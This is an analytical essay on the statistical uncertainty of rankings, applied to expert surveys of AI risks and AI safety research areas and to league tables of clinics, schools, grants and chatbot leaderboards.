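With real data, the number of compatible orders can be enormous even when the list is informative. Rising applied the method to average commuting times in the 50 American states and Washington, DC, and found about 10²⁷ compatible orders, or only about 7 in every 10⁴⁰ possible orders. The top of the list is nearly settled. Maryland and New York surely have the two longest commutes, followed by New Jersey and Washington, DC, though the order within each pair is uncertain. Most of the other states form one large group that cannot be split into a clearly higher and a clearly lower part.

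The set of compatible orders can also contain information that rank intervals lose. In Rising's five-item example, the first item could rank anywhere from 1st to 3rd and the fourth anywhere from 2nd to 5th. An order with the fourth item 2nd and the first item 3rd fits every rank interval. But it isn't a compatible order, because the intervals around the two items' estimates don't overlap and the first item's interval is ahead.

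Rising's guarantee is that the compatible orders include the true one with 95% probability, provided that all the intervals contain their true values at once 95% of the time. Published charts rarely meet this condition, and separate 95% intervals don't satisfy it. If their errors are independent, five such intervals all contain their true values about 77% of the time, and 24 do about 29% of the time. To reach 95% for a list of 24, each interval would have to extend about 3.1 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96.

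The true order can be compatible with the intervals even when some of them miss the true values, so the real coverage is higher than these figures. In one of Rising's simulations, with 1,000 items and intervals that were each right only half the time, the compatible orders included the true one in 89% of trials. However, neighbouring items in that simulation were almost four standard errors apart. If 24 risks were nearly tied and each had its own 95% interval, an average of about 0.8 pairs would have intervals that don't overlap and are in the wrong order, and a single such pair excludes the true order.

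### The Delphi study's top five again

The intervals for the probability of catastrophe from the five leading risks all include the range from 16.9% to 18.1%. The five values could fall in any order within that range, so the published intervals are compatible with all 120 possible rankings of these risks. Wider intervals, designed to cover all five values jointly, would also allow every ranking.

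An order is compatible if the intervals don't rule it out, but it may still be very unlikely. False information comes above dangerous capabilities in 60 of the 120 orders. Those 60 orders together have a probability of about 0.5%, assuming normal and independent errors and a flat prior, as in the pairwise calculation. This agrees with the pairwise result, in which dangerous capabilities had a better than 99% chance of belonging above false information.

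Ranked by their estimates, the five risks are in the order dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, competitive dynamics, and false information. On the same assumptions, this order has about a 13% chance of being exactly right, compared with 0.8% if all 120 possible orders were equally likely. At least one pair is therefore probably in the wrong order.

Rank intervals also tend to widen as the number of comparisons grows. Suppose these five risks were the whole list. Dangerous capabilities would then have four comparisons, and its lead over false information would need to exceed a Bonferroni multiplier of 2.50 standard errors. The lead is 2.58, so its marginal rank interval would run from 1st to 4th. If we allow for the lopsided interval around false information, however, the lead shrinks to 2.43 and falls below that threshold. Simultaneous intervals cover all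 ten pairs, which raises the multiplier to 2.81. No pair differs by that much, so every risk could hold any of the five places. In the full list of 24, the multipliers are 3.07 for marginal intervals and 3.74 for simultaneous ones, and the method separates none of the five from one another.

A funder who chose to compare these two risks before seeing the estimates can be fairly confident about their order, but someone who picked them because they had the largest gap in the list has weaker evidence from the same numbers.

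### How far could a research area move?

The variances that O'Brien and colleagues published for 15 research areas are enough to work out rough rank ranges for some of them. Let I be an area's mean importance and T its mean tractability. If the errors in the two means are independent, the standard error of the promise score is approximately

√(T² × variance of importance ÷ number of raters + I² × variance of tractability ÷ number of raters)

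For oversight of LLM-agents, I is 4.67 and T is 4.22, with variances of 0.50 and 0.44, and nine people answered each question. The standard error is √(0.99 + 1.07), or 1.43 points, so the 95% interval for the score runs from 16.9 to 22.5. If every other score stays fixed, the upper limit is above the first-place score of 21.25, and the lower limit is just below the 15th-place score of 17.00.

"Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" is in 45th place, with the highest combined variance of all the ranked areas. Its 12 raters gave it means of 3.92 and 3.33. (These are the only averages of 12 whole-number ratings that fit both the score and the variances, and the range of places comes out the same whichever belongs to importance.)

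The third area in the table, on detecting hidden abilities in AI models, had the most raters and the closest agreement.

| Research area | Place | Raters | Promise score | Standard error | 95% interval | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of LLM-agents | 4th | 9 | 19.70 | 1.43 | 16.9 to 22.5 | 1st to 15th or 16th |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45th | 12 | 13.06 | 2.50 | 8.2 to 17.9 | 11th to 71st |
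| Previously unmeasured or latent capabilities | 6th | 16 | 18.59 | 0.82 | 17.0 to 20.2 | about 3rd to 15th |

Verifiable architectures could hold any of 61 of the 76 places. Its raters disagreed widely about both questions, and scores are closer together lower down the list. The first ten areas span 3.25 points, but those from 54th to 63rd place span only 1.73, so an error of the same size moves an area more places there.

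These ranges are too narrow because they hold the other 75 scores fixed, though those scores have errors too. A proper rank interval would use the standard error of every gap, but most of the variances are unpublished. We can still compare the two areas from the worked example, oversight of LLM-agents and verifiable architectures, which are 41 places apart. The gap between their scores is 6.64 points with a standard error of 2.9, or 2.3 standard errors. That is enough to pass an ordinary test for a single pair. A method that guards against error across the whole list could not separate them, because 2.3 is well below the Bonferroni multipliers for 76 items, which are 3.40 for one item's comparisons and 4.29 for all 2,850 pairs.

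The calculation also assumes that ratings of importance and tractability are uncorrelated, but people who think an area is important may also think it is tractable. If the correlation were 0.5 among the nine people who rated LLM-agent oversight, the standard error of that area's score would rise from 1.43 to about 1.75. A negative correlation would lower the standard error.

### Small panels

The multipliers above come from the normal curve, which describes the average of many ratings well but may be a poor fit for nine. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the csranks software assumes normality and isn't suited to small samples.

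Chandra and Xie offer an alternative that is valid at any sample size. They treat the data as generated from the true values and random noise, so subtracting the noise would recover the true order. The noise is unknown, but if its distribution is known, one can define a region that contains the noise 95% of the time. The method takes possible noise values from that region, works out which orders each would imply, and keeps them all. In practice, it also screens out orders that differ too much from the observed one, which saves computing time but adds a small error.

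A test of the method used lists of the largest fortunes in five countries and ranked the countries by the 75th percentile of wealth among the people listed. The method gave Russia (1st) and India (2nd) one possible place each, and the United States, Germany and China two or three each. With a simultaneous bootstrap and a Bonferroni correction, each of the five countries could be anywhere from 1st to 5th.

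But the rank intervals in some of the examples look too narrow. For the 2023–24 English Premier League season, the method gives Newcastle United an interval containing only 4th place. Newcastle's goal difference was 8 better than Aston Villa's over 38 matches, or about 0.2 goals a match. With around three goals in a typical match, chance alone gives a single match's goal difference a standard deviation of about 1.7. The standard error of the gap between the two teams is therefore roughly 0.4 goals a match, about twice Newcastle's lead, so the lead is too small to establish which team belongs in 4th place.

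In simulations with 16 populations and 100 observations from each, the 95% rank intervals contained the true place 98% of the time, but they were 9.4 places long on average. The coverage guarantee holds for small samples, but it doesn't make the ranks more precise, and most of the research areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey had far fewer than 100 ratings.

### This list or the next one

All the intervals so far are confidence intervals. They estimate where an item would stand on one list if there were no chance error, and they shrink as data accumulate, though sometimes slowly. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 45 chatbots using people's choices between pairs of answers. Even with more than 2,000 comparisons for each chatbot, the runner-up's interval ran from 2nd to 7th place, while the leader's included only 1st.

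A prediction interval gives a range for the place an item will take on a new list. Neuhof and Benjamini developed theirs for AI models scored on many tests, where a model may place 2nd in economics and 9th in algebra. For each model, they build a confidence interval for its rank on each test, then drop the lowest lower limits and the highest upper limits, a fixed share of each. The remaining range will contain the model's true place on a new test with a known minimum probability, as long as the new test comes from the same population of tests as the old ones.

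More data on each test narrows a prediction interval only up to a point, because the model's true place varies from test to test. In simulations, raising the number of tests from 20 to 60 barely changed the interval's width.

Two items can also have the same prediction interval for different reasons. Across 51 data sets, two of the leading prediction methods had identical intervals. The first method's place was uncertain on most of the data sets, while the second's was often well determined but varied between them. More data would help to determine the first method's place, but for the second, a user would do better to ask which kind of data set they have.

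A confidence interval for an AI risk's rank gives a range for where the risk would rank if the Delphi study had put the same questions to the whole pool of similar experts. A government planning for several years may care more about where the risk will rank in the next survey, with a different panel and perhaps a different definition of catastrophe. Too few surveys exist to calculate a prediction interval for that. Neuhof and Benjamini's method needs at least three comparable lists, and with three it can guarantee no more than 50% coverage. A 95% prediction interval would require at least 39 lists.

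## Why do items with few ratings end up at the top and the bottom?

An average of three ratings varies more by chance than an average of 16, so items with few ratings tend to end up at the top and bottom of a ranking. Suppose that all the research areas in O'Brien's survey were equally important, with a true average of 3.8, and that individual ratings had a variance of 1.2. An average of three ratings would be above 4.5 about 13% of the time, and an average of 16 ratings about 0.5% of the time. Averages below 3.1 would be just as common.

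The survey results fit this pattern. Eight of the 76 areas ranked in O'Brien and colleagues' survey received only three importance ratings each, and they came 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th. The 14 areas with ten or more ratings all came between 6th and 72nd.

| Ratings of importance | Number of areas | Lowest and highest mean | Standard deviation of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
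| 3 | 8 | 2.00 and 5.00 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 21 | 3.00 and 4.75 | 0.54 |
| 5 to 9 | 33 | 2.60 and 4.67 | 0.52 |
| 10 or more | 14 | 2.90 and 4.38 | 0.44 |

However, small samples can't explain all of this. Dropping from four ratings to three should increase the chance error by about 15%, but the spread of the means more than doubles. The eight areas seem to come from only three of the survey's categories. Four of the areas, including the bottom three, belong to the mathematical theory of deep learning, and the same three people probably rated all four. If those three were harsh raters, or if deep learning theory really does little to prevent severe harm, all four areas would rank low together. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than eight independent cases would be.

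### Three identical ratings

The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for the importance of the top-ranked area, because all three raters gave it a 5. Bootstrapping also gives zero, because every resample of three 5s is three 5s. But even if only 60% of qualified researchers would give the area a 5, three picked at random would all do so about 22% of the time.

Using ratings from the other areas gives a better estimate of the error. If ratings vary about as much in every area, we can use a single variance, σ², for all of them. The published variances for importance average 0.43 for the five areas with the most agreement and 2.10 for the ten with the least, so 1.2 is a reasonable middle value. The standard error of the mean of three ratings is then √(1.2/3), or 0.63 points, even when all three are the same.

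### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the average of all items, more strongly the less data it rests on. There are two sources of information about an area's true importance. One is the overall mean, which misses the true value by an amount with variance τ², the variance of true importance between areas. The other is the area's own mean, which misses by an amount with variance σ²/n, where n is the number of ratings. If both kinds of miss follow a normal distribution, the best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance. The weight on the area's own mean is

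w = (n/σ²) ÷ (n/σ² + 1/τ²) = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

and the rest of the weight goes to the overall mean. The table below assumes that σ² is 1.2, τ² is 0.3 and the overall mean is 3.8.

| Research area | Ratings | Mean importance | Weight on own mean | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 3 | 5.00 | 0.43 | 4.31 |
| Evaluations for deception and scheming | 4 | 4.75 | 0.50 | 4.28 |
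| Oversight of LLM-agents | 9 | 4.67 | 0.69 | 4.40 |
| Previously unmeasured or latent capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 3 | 2.00 | 0.43 | 3.03 |

Oversight of LLM-agents rises from joint fifth to first for importance. Scaling patterns still score higher than latent capabilities, but their lead falls from 0.62 points to 0.05.

Even that small lead depends on the value assumed for τ². The 76 importance means have a variance of 0.435. If σ² is 1.2, chance error accounts for about 0.222 of this on average, which leaves 0.213 for τ². With that value, latent capabilities rank higher, at 4.23 to 4.22. The two areas swap places at a τ² of about 0.23, and the survey data are too imprecise to show whether the true τ² is above or below that.

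Consumer websites use the same formula. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how the beer review site BeerAdvocate used it. The site in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used a higher number than ten, and that lowering it changed the rankings dramatically, with little-known beers overtaking popular ones. In the research survey, the number of extra ratings is σ²/τ², or four with the values in the table.

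### When shrinkage is unjustified

Shrinkage assumes that the items are exchangeable, which means we have no reason to expect one item to be better than another before seeing the scores. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter make this their default assumption for schools and hospitals, after adjusting for differences in pupils or patients. *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2014) shows shrunken estimates for 266 English schools with a median year group of 190 pupils. About half of the schools' intervals include the overall average. Schools do similar work, so it makes sense to pull an uncertain estimate for one school towards the average of the others.

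Research areas are less alike. "Optimization and loss landscape analysis" is a branch of deep learning theory, and the four areas in that category have a mean importance of 2.33. Shrinking the area's score of 2.00 towards 2.33 instead of 3.8, with the same weight, gives 2.2 instead of 3.0. The category may be a fairer comparison, but its average probably comes from the same three people, so shrinking towards it would not correct for any harshness they share.

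Shrinkage can also mislead if the number of ratings is related to an item's true value. An area may have few raters because it is new and few people work on it yet. If new areas tend to differ in value from established ones, the average of the whole list is a poor value to shrink their scores toward.

More ratings reduce the dependence on these choices. Going from three ratings to 16 raises the weight on an area's own mean from 0.43 to 0.80. To get more ratings, O'Brien's team contacted another 45 experts in categories with few answers after a preliminary look at the responses, but several categories still had too few ratings to rank.

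### Expected rank and the probability of being best

An item's expected rank is its average place across all plausible values of the true scores. It equals 1 plus the sum of each other item's probability of belonging above this one. Laird and Louis proposed ranking items this way in 1989.

For the Delphi study's top five risks, the pairwise probabilities calculated earlier give these expected ranks for the probability of catastrophe:

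- dangerous capabilities: 1.7
- weapons and cyberattacks: 2.0
- power centralization: 3.0
- competitive dynamics: 3.6
- false information: 4.7

The order is the same as before. Lin and colleagues showed in 2006 that expected ranks minimise the average squared error in the items' places. Other aims, such as identifying the best tenth of a list, can require a different rule.

Ranking items by their probability of being best favours poorly measured items. Suppose research areas A, B and C have many ratings, and their true scores are all very close to 4, in an unknown order. Area D has few ratings, and its true score has a 40% chance of being 5 and a 60% chance of being 2.

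| Area | Mean score | Probability of being best | Probability of being worst | Expected rank | SUCRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 4.0 | 20% | 13% | 2.4 | 53% |
| D | 3.2 | 40% | 60% | 2.8 | 40% |

D is the area most likely to be best, with a 40% chance, because A, B and C split the other 60%. It is also the most likely to be worst and has the lowest mean score. A funder who ranked by the probability of being best would choose D and would probably get the worst of the four.

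Medical researchers face this problem when they combine trials of several treatments for the same condition. Many use SUCRA, short for "surface under the cumulative ranking curve", which Salanti, Ades and Ioannidis introduced in 2011. For each treatment, they calculate the probability that it ranks first, in the top two, and so on down to second-to-last place, then average these probabilities. D's chances of being first, in the top two and in the top three are all 40%, so its SUCRA is 40%. A's chances are 20%, 53% and 87%, so its SUCRA is 53%.

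SUCRA rescales the expected rank to run from 0% for an item that is certainly last to 100% for one that is certainly first. With K items, it equals (K − expected rank) ÷ (K − 1). Unlike the probability of being best, it accounts for the risk of a low rank. But it depends only on ranks, so an item that is certain to be best gets 100%, even if it is better by only a trivial amount.

### The winner's curse

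The top item's score usually reflects some luck as well as merit, so it tends to be too high. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the same effect in decisions between alternatives. If three alternatives are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

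The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction fixed an error in the simulation. With true values one standard error apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the best alternative ranks first 73% of the time. At three standard errors apart, the overestimate is 0.07 and the best alternative ranks first 98% of the time.

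Ordinary intervals don't allow for this. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of methods for the problem, explains that a 95% interval is no longer guaranteed to have 95% coverage when the same data are used to choose the item it describes. If 24 risks were truly equal and their errors independent, the interval for the top risk would contain its true value only about 54% of the time (0.975²⁴). *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) points out the opposite problem at the bottom of the list, where estimates are too low on average.

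Gelman (2026) writes in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem with choosing the top-ranked item is an overly optimistic estimate of the result, not a bad decision. This is true when all the estimates are equally precise, because shrinkage then pulls them toward the average by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

Picking the option with the highest estimate can lead to a poor choice when some estimates are less precise than others. The blogger titotal (2026), in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. When the errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but the top charity was truly the best slightly more than half the time. In a second simulation, half of the charities were "speculative", with errors four times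 as large but true effects no better on average. A speculative charity came top 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as funding whichever charity came top.

In the simulation, shrinkage gave a weight of 0.8 to the estimates for well-measured charities and 0.2 to those for speculative ones. After this adjustment, the winner's estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, and the choice between the leading speculative charity and the leading well-measured one was right 75% of the time, up from about 30%. But titotal chose the spread of effects and errors and so knew both, while a real evaluator has to estimate them.

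### Correcting the winner's score

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) corrects the estimate for the top-ranked item without assuming how the true values are distributed. The method considers only results that would still rank that item first, and finds the true value for which half of those results would be above the observed estimate and half below.

In the Delphi study, dangerous capabilities has the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. The corrected estimate for dangerous capabilities is the true value at which half of all estimates above 21.0% would also be above 21.5%. If we treat the errors as normal and independent, that value is 13.8%. If weapons and cyberattacks had been at 16.6%, the corrected estimate would have been 21.4%, almost the same as the original.

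A correction from 21.5% to 13.8% is hard to believe, since it would put the leader below the published estimate for fourth place. The correction is so large because the leader's estimate is only just above the runner-up's, as we would expect if it had won by luck. The 95% interval is even less useful, because its lower end falls below −20%, which is impossible for a probability. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that these intervals can become infinitely long when the leading items are close. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore also offer a hybrid method, which limits the interval's length by combining the conditional interval with a wider one that is valid for all the items at once.

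Funders often support several items from the top of a list. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) develops intervals that are valid for the group of items the data selected.

### The dispute among charity evaluators

Charity evaluators have argued about these corrections since at least 2011, when Karnofsky objected to choosing charities by rough calculations of expected value. Suppose the effects of possible actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates the effect of one action as X, with a standard error of X. Shrinkage reduces the estimate to X/(X² + 1). A claimed effect of 10 becomes about 0.10, and a claimed effect of 100 becomes about 0.01. On these assumptions, a more extravagant claim with equally weak support deserves less weight.

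Toby Ord of Giving What We Can, which also recommended charities, agreed in a comment that raw estimates need shrinking, but argued that a normal or log-normal distribution is sometimes the wrong starting point. Some health programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost, and a log-normal distribution fits neither kind.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the assumed spread in cost-effectiveness. Suppose an estimate of $100 per life saved describes a programme in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of ten, the figure is about $260. Barry thought the two organisations disagreed mainly about this spread, which corresponds to τ² in the shrinkage formula.

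Chris Smith, who had worked at GiveWell, argued on Coverage Critic (2019) that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic because evaluators understand their own uncertainty too poorly to express it in precise probabilities. Noah Haber took the opposite view in an essay that shared first place in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work. He wanted GiveWell to give every input a probability distribution, simulate the results and rank programmes by a cautious figure such as the 20th percentile.

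GiveWell declined to rank programmes by a low percentile. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), it says its researchers already discount weak evidence before it enters their models, so ranking this way would penalise uncertain programmes twice. For example, they multiply the effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 0.13, because the result comes from a single trial and seems implausibly large. They barely discount the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine, because several good trials agree. GiveWell also admits that some of its inputs were probably mostly noise, and that it can't check whether its discounts bring it closer to the truth.

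A low percentile and shrinkage also treat poor scores differently. Shrinkage raises the importance score of loss landscape analysis from 2.00 to 3.03, because three low ratings are partly bad luck. The 20th percentile would lower the score to about 1.5. Haber's rule therefore penalizes uncertainty rather than correcting for chance error.

According to titotal, GiveWell is right to avoid correcting twice, but its discounts seem to treat each programme separately and may not allow for the effect of choosing the best of many. If two programmes receive equally careful scrutiny but one remains far more uncertain, the more uncertain one still has an unfair advantage. This criticism only applies if the discounts are too small, because an estimate that already reflects everything the evaluator believes, including how much programmes really differ, needs no further correction for selection.

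Survey organisers have an easier task than GiveWell because they can estimate both variances from their own data. They can estimate σ² from the individual ratings, and τ² from the spread of the averages after subtracting chance error. O'Brien's team could therefore publish shrunken scores next to the raw ones without collecting more data.

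## How often do rankings change when the exercise is repeated?

About a quarter of all pairs of British fertility clinics changed order from one yearly league table to the next. Researchers have measured such changes mainly in health, education and research funding, where organisations publish a ranking every year or keep the individual scores. A repeated ranking can change because chance error differs each time or because the true values have changed. For example, a clinic may have improved, or experts may have changed their minds. The margins of error from a single survey cover only chance error.

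### Clinics, surgeons and schools

*Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 1998) examined 25,730 treatments at 52 clinics between April 1994 and March 1995, using live birth rates that the regulator had adjusted for patients' ages and other factors. The adjusted rates ran from 4.9% to 23.7% per treatment cycle, and 18 clinics differed significantly from the national average. Even so, the rank intervals placed only one clinic confidently in the bottom quarter and five in the top quarter. Bourne Hall, with 1,315 treatments, ranked 25th from the bottom, with an interval from 15th to 36th.

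Marshall and Spiegelhalter then compared 47 clinics that also appeared in the previous year's table. The rank correlation between the two years was 0.65, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. In their list of every clinic's change in rank, the median move was seven places, 17 clinics moved ten places or more, and about 26% of the 1,081 pairs of clinics changed order.

Most of this movement may be due to chance. Only five of the 47 clinics had a significant change in their birth rate, and chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level. Sheffield Fertility Centre dropped 22 places after its birth rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, which was not a significant change. However, the three clinics that moved more than 23 places all had significant changes in their birth rates.

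Rankings of heart surgeons in New York State changed even more. The state published death rates for named surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Green and Wintfeld, cited by Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, found that 46% of the surgeons switched from one half of the list to the other in one year. If the order had been random each time, about 50% would have switched halves.

Green and Wintfeld took the movement in the surgeons' rankings as a sign that the adjustment for patients' illness was inaccurate. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought so much movement was inevitable in a ranking of people who perform about equally well. They calculated rank intervals for 17 of the surgeons and could place only five confidently in the upper or lower half of that group.

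The two explanations call for different remedies. A better adjustment would help if the current one is at fault, but separating surgeons who are nearly tied would take more data. Each of these surgeons had done only a few hundred operations in three years.

Claims about improvement are harder to support than claims about rank. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also looked at exam results from one English education authority in 1993 and 1994, where schools entered an average of 44 pupils a year. Results averaged over both years separated a few schools at opposite ends of the list. The changes between years did not separate any two schools, because each change contains the chance errors of both years.

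### Choosing a school from old results

Parents who chose an English secondary school in autumn 2008 could look up the exam results of pupils who finished in 2007, but their own children would take the same exams in 2014. *The Limitations of Using School League Tables to Inform School Choice* (Leckie and Goldstein, 2009) examines how well the earlier results predict the later ones. It uses a sample of 274 schools with about 190 pupils each and adjusts for the pupils' attainment at age 11 and their backgrounds. About 60% of the schools differed significantly from the average in 2007, but only about 5% did in predictions for 2014 based on the same data.

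The drop depends on the correlation, ρ, between schools' true effects in the two years. To predict a school's future effect, we multiply its current estimate by ρ, which pulls it towards the average. Even with current data on unlimited pupils, the prediction's standard error would be √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the true effects. Leckie and Goldstein estimated a ρ of 0.69 from pupils who took their exams five years apart, and noted that the figure for seven years would be lower. At 0.69, the standard error is at least 72% of the standard deviation of the true effects.

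If the true effects follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.69 also means that about 26% of all pairs of schools truly change order over five years. This is close to the figure for the fertility clinics, but none of it is due to chance error. Many schools in the top quarter in 2002 were below average seven years later, according to the University of Bristol briefing *School League Tables*.

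Leckie and Goldstein accept that the 2007 estimates are the right ones for an inspector deciding which schools to investigate. A funder choosing research to support over the next few years is in the same position as a parent choosing a school, because the money will pay for future work.

### Medical treatments and research grants

Medical treatments are closer to AI safety interventions than schools are, because people rank treatments to choose one. Researchers often combine trials of several treatments for the same condition and rank the treatments. Ludovic Trinquart and colleagues reanalysed a set of these rankings and found no evidence of a difference between the best-ranked treatment and the second in 90% of comparisons, or between the best and the third in 71%, according to Medical Xpress' *Treatment rankings derived from network meta-analyses have a substantial degree of imprecision*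 (2016).

These percentages suggest that trials, which measure patients' health directly, seldom establish which treatment is best. They don't measure how often rankings would change if the exercise were repeated, because a difference that isn't significant at the 5% level can still be evidence for one order over the other.

The top-ranked option can also change when reviewers alter the set of comparisons. In *Exercise Interventions for PTSD*, a 2026 review of exercise for post-traumatic stress, resistance exercise had a 47.9% probability of being best and yoga 40.4%, but yoga had the better expected rank. When the reviewers defined the network of treatments more broadly, a different treatment ranked first.

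Grant decisions are closer still to the AI surveys, since a panel of experts scores proposals and the funder draws a line across the list. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, studied 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. Each went to one of 45 panels with seven to 13 members, and the council funded 620 of them. The researchers resampled the members' scores many times to imitate slightly different panels and checked which proposals stayed on the same side of the funding line:

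| Outcome across the resampled panels | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always funded | 255 | 9% |
| Sometimes funded | 788 | 29% |
| Never funded | 1,662 | 61% |

Of the 620 proposals that received money, 59% lost it in at least one resample. This figure sounds worse than it is, because a single loss was enough to count a proposal as "sometimes funded". But the resamples drew only on the original panel members, who had all heard the same discussion, usually led by one or two spokespeople for each proposal. Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to disagree more often than their resamples did.

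Reliability varied widely between panels. In the least reliable one, only one proposal was always funded, and another ranked anywhere from fifth to last. In the most reliable one, six proposals had the same score from every member, so resampling could not move them.

Some funders have had proposals reviewed a second time. Graves and colleagues cite a study in which new reviewers assessed 75 proposals that America's National Science Foundation had funded and 75 that it had rejected. The decision changed for 25% of them, compared with about half if the new decisions had been made by coin toss.

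Another study they cite compared two similar review processes on 248 proposals. Agreement was 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.44 when the researchers sorted the proposals into two groups, clearly fundable and not clearly fundable. Reviewers may therefore agree more on which proposals belong in the top group than on how to rank them, although 0.44 is far from perfect agreement.

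### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI language models by public vote. A user types a request, two models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, the probability that language model i beats language model j is 1/(1 + e^−(θi − θj)), where θi and θj are their scores.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. Testing every possible set of votes would take too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates all the scores exactly. The recalculation confirms any change the method finds, but the method may miss a smaller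 set of votes that would also change the top-ranked model.

| Data | Votes or matches | Removals that change first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

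The two Chatbot Arena votes were both surprising losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, which ranked second, to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it takes first place from another version of GPT-4. Surprising results move the scores more than expected ones. If a model has a 95% chance of winning and loses, the loss pulls its score down nearly twice as hard as a loss to an equal opponent would.

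MT-bench's ranking is the most stable, which Huang and colleagues think is because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. But it compares only six models, so larger gaps between them may also explain the stability.

Huang's team looked for the votes whose removal would do most to change the leader. Removing two of the 57,477 votes at random would almost never change it. The result therefore shows that the top two models were practically tied, not that the Arena's ranking flips often.

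In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, removing one of the top research area's four tractability ratings at random would have at least a one in four chance of costing it first place. The four ratings have a mean of 4.25, so at least one must be a 5. Without that 5, the mean falls to 4.00 and the area's promise score falls from 21.25 to 20.00, which puts it third.

### Judges of AI safety grants and research

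Two small experiments tested whether people who know the field agree on the value of particular pieces of work. The first, reported in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), involved six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They valued 15 documents, ranging from an internet forum comment to the Claude Shannon paper that founded information theory. Using an app, they compared two documents at a time and estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other.

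The six researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders, with a few exceptions. For example, Linch Zhang, who wrote one of the documents, ranked it higher than the others did. The similarity is not very surprising, because the list included both a forum comment and a founding paper of a science.

The values were much further apart. One judge valued the top document about 126,000 times as highly as the bottom one, and another judge's ratio was about 4 trillion.

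The judges also contradicted themselves. One rated document M as twice as valuable as L, L as 100 times as valuable as K, and K as twice as valuable as J. Those ratings imply that M is 400 times as valuable as J, but when comparing the two directly, the judge put the ratio at 33. Another judge, who took particular care to be consistent, still had one pair whose ratio was 10 by one chain of comparisons and 50,000 by another. These contradictions could only involve the size of the gaps between documents, because the app's sorting method made circular preferences impossible. The judges had spent only an hour or two on the task, and Sempere thinks more time would have improved their answers.

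The second experiment is closer to a real funding decision. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) reports how six researchers valued nine grants that the foundation Open Philanthropy had made four years earlier. Most of them used two methods, both of which produced 90% intervals. In one method, they compared pairs of grants in the app. In the other, they built a tree in which they compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and the reference grants with a year of work by a well-known AI safety researcher.

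Five researchers each valued nine grants twice, giving 45 pairs of 90% intervals. In 19 pairs, the two intervals did not overlap. The most consistent researcher had one such pair and the least consistent had six. If the intervals were well calibrated, both intervals in a pair would contain the true value at least 80% of the time. Two intervals that contain the same value must overlap, so no more than about nine of the 45 pairs should have failed to overlap. Sempere concluded that the intervals were generally too narrow.

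The researchers then discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates, which mostly agreed. For a grant to study the global politics of AI, all six final intervals overlapped. However, one of them was so wide that it would overlap with almost anything. It ran from 0.1 to 1,000 on a scale where the nine grants were meant to total about 100.

People may agree after a discussion because they have shared what they know or because they have deferred to one another. Sempere treats such agreement as weak evidence of accuracy and suggests checking it by having a separate group value the same grants independently. The Delphi study's final ratings need the same check, because the experts gave them after seeing one another's answers.

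### AI in yearly surveys of global risks

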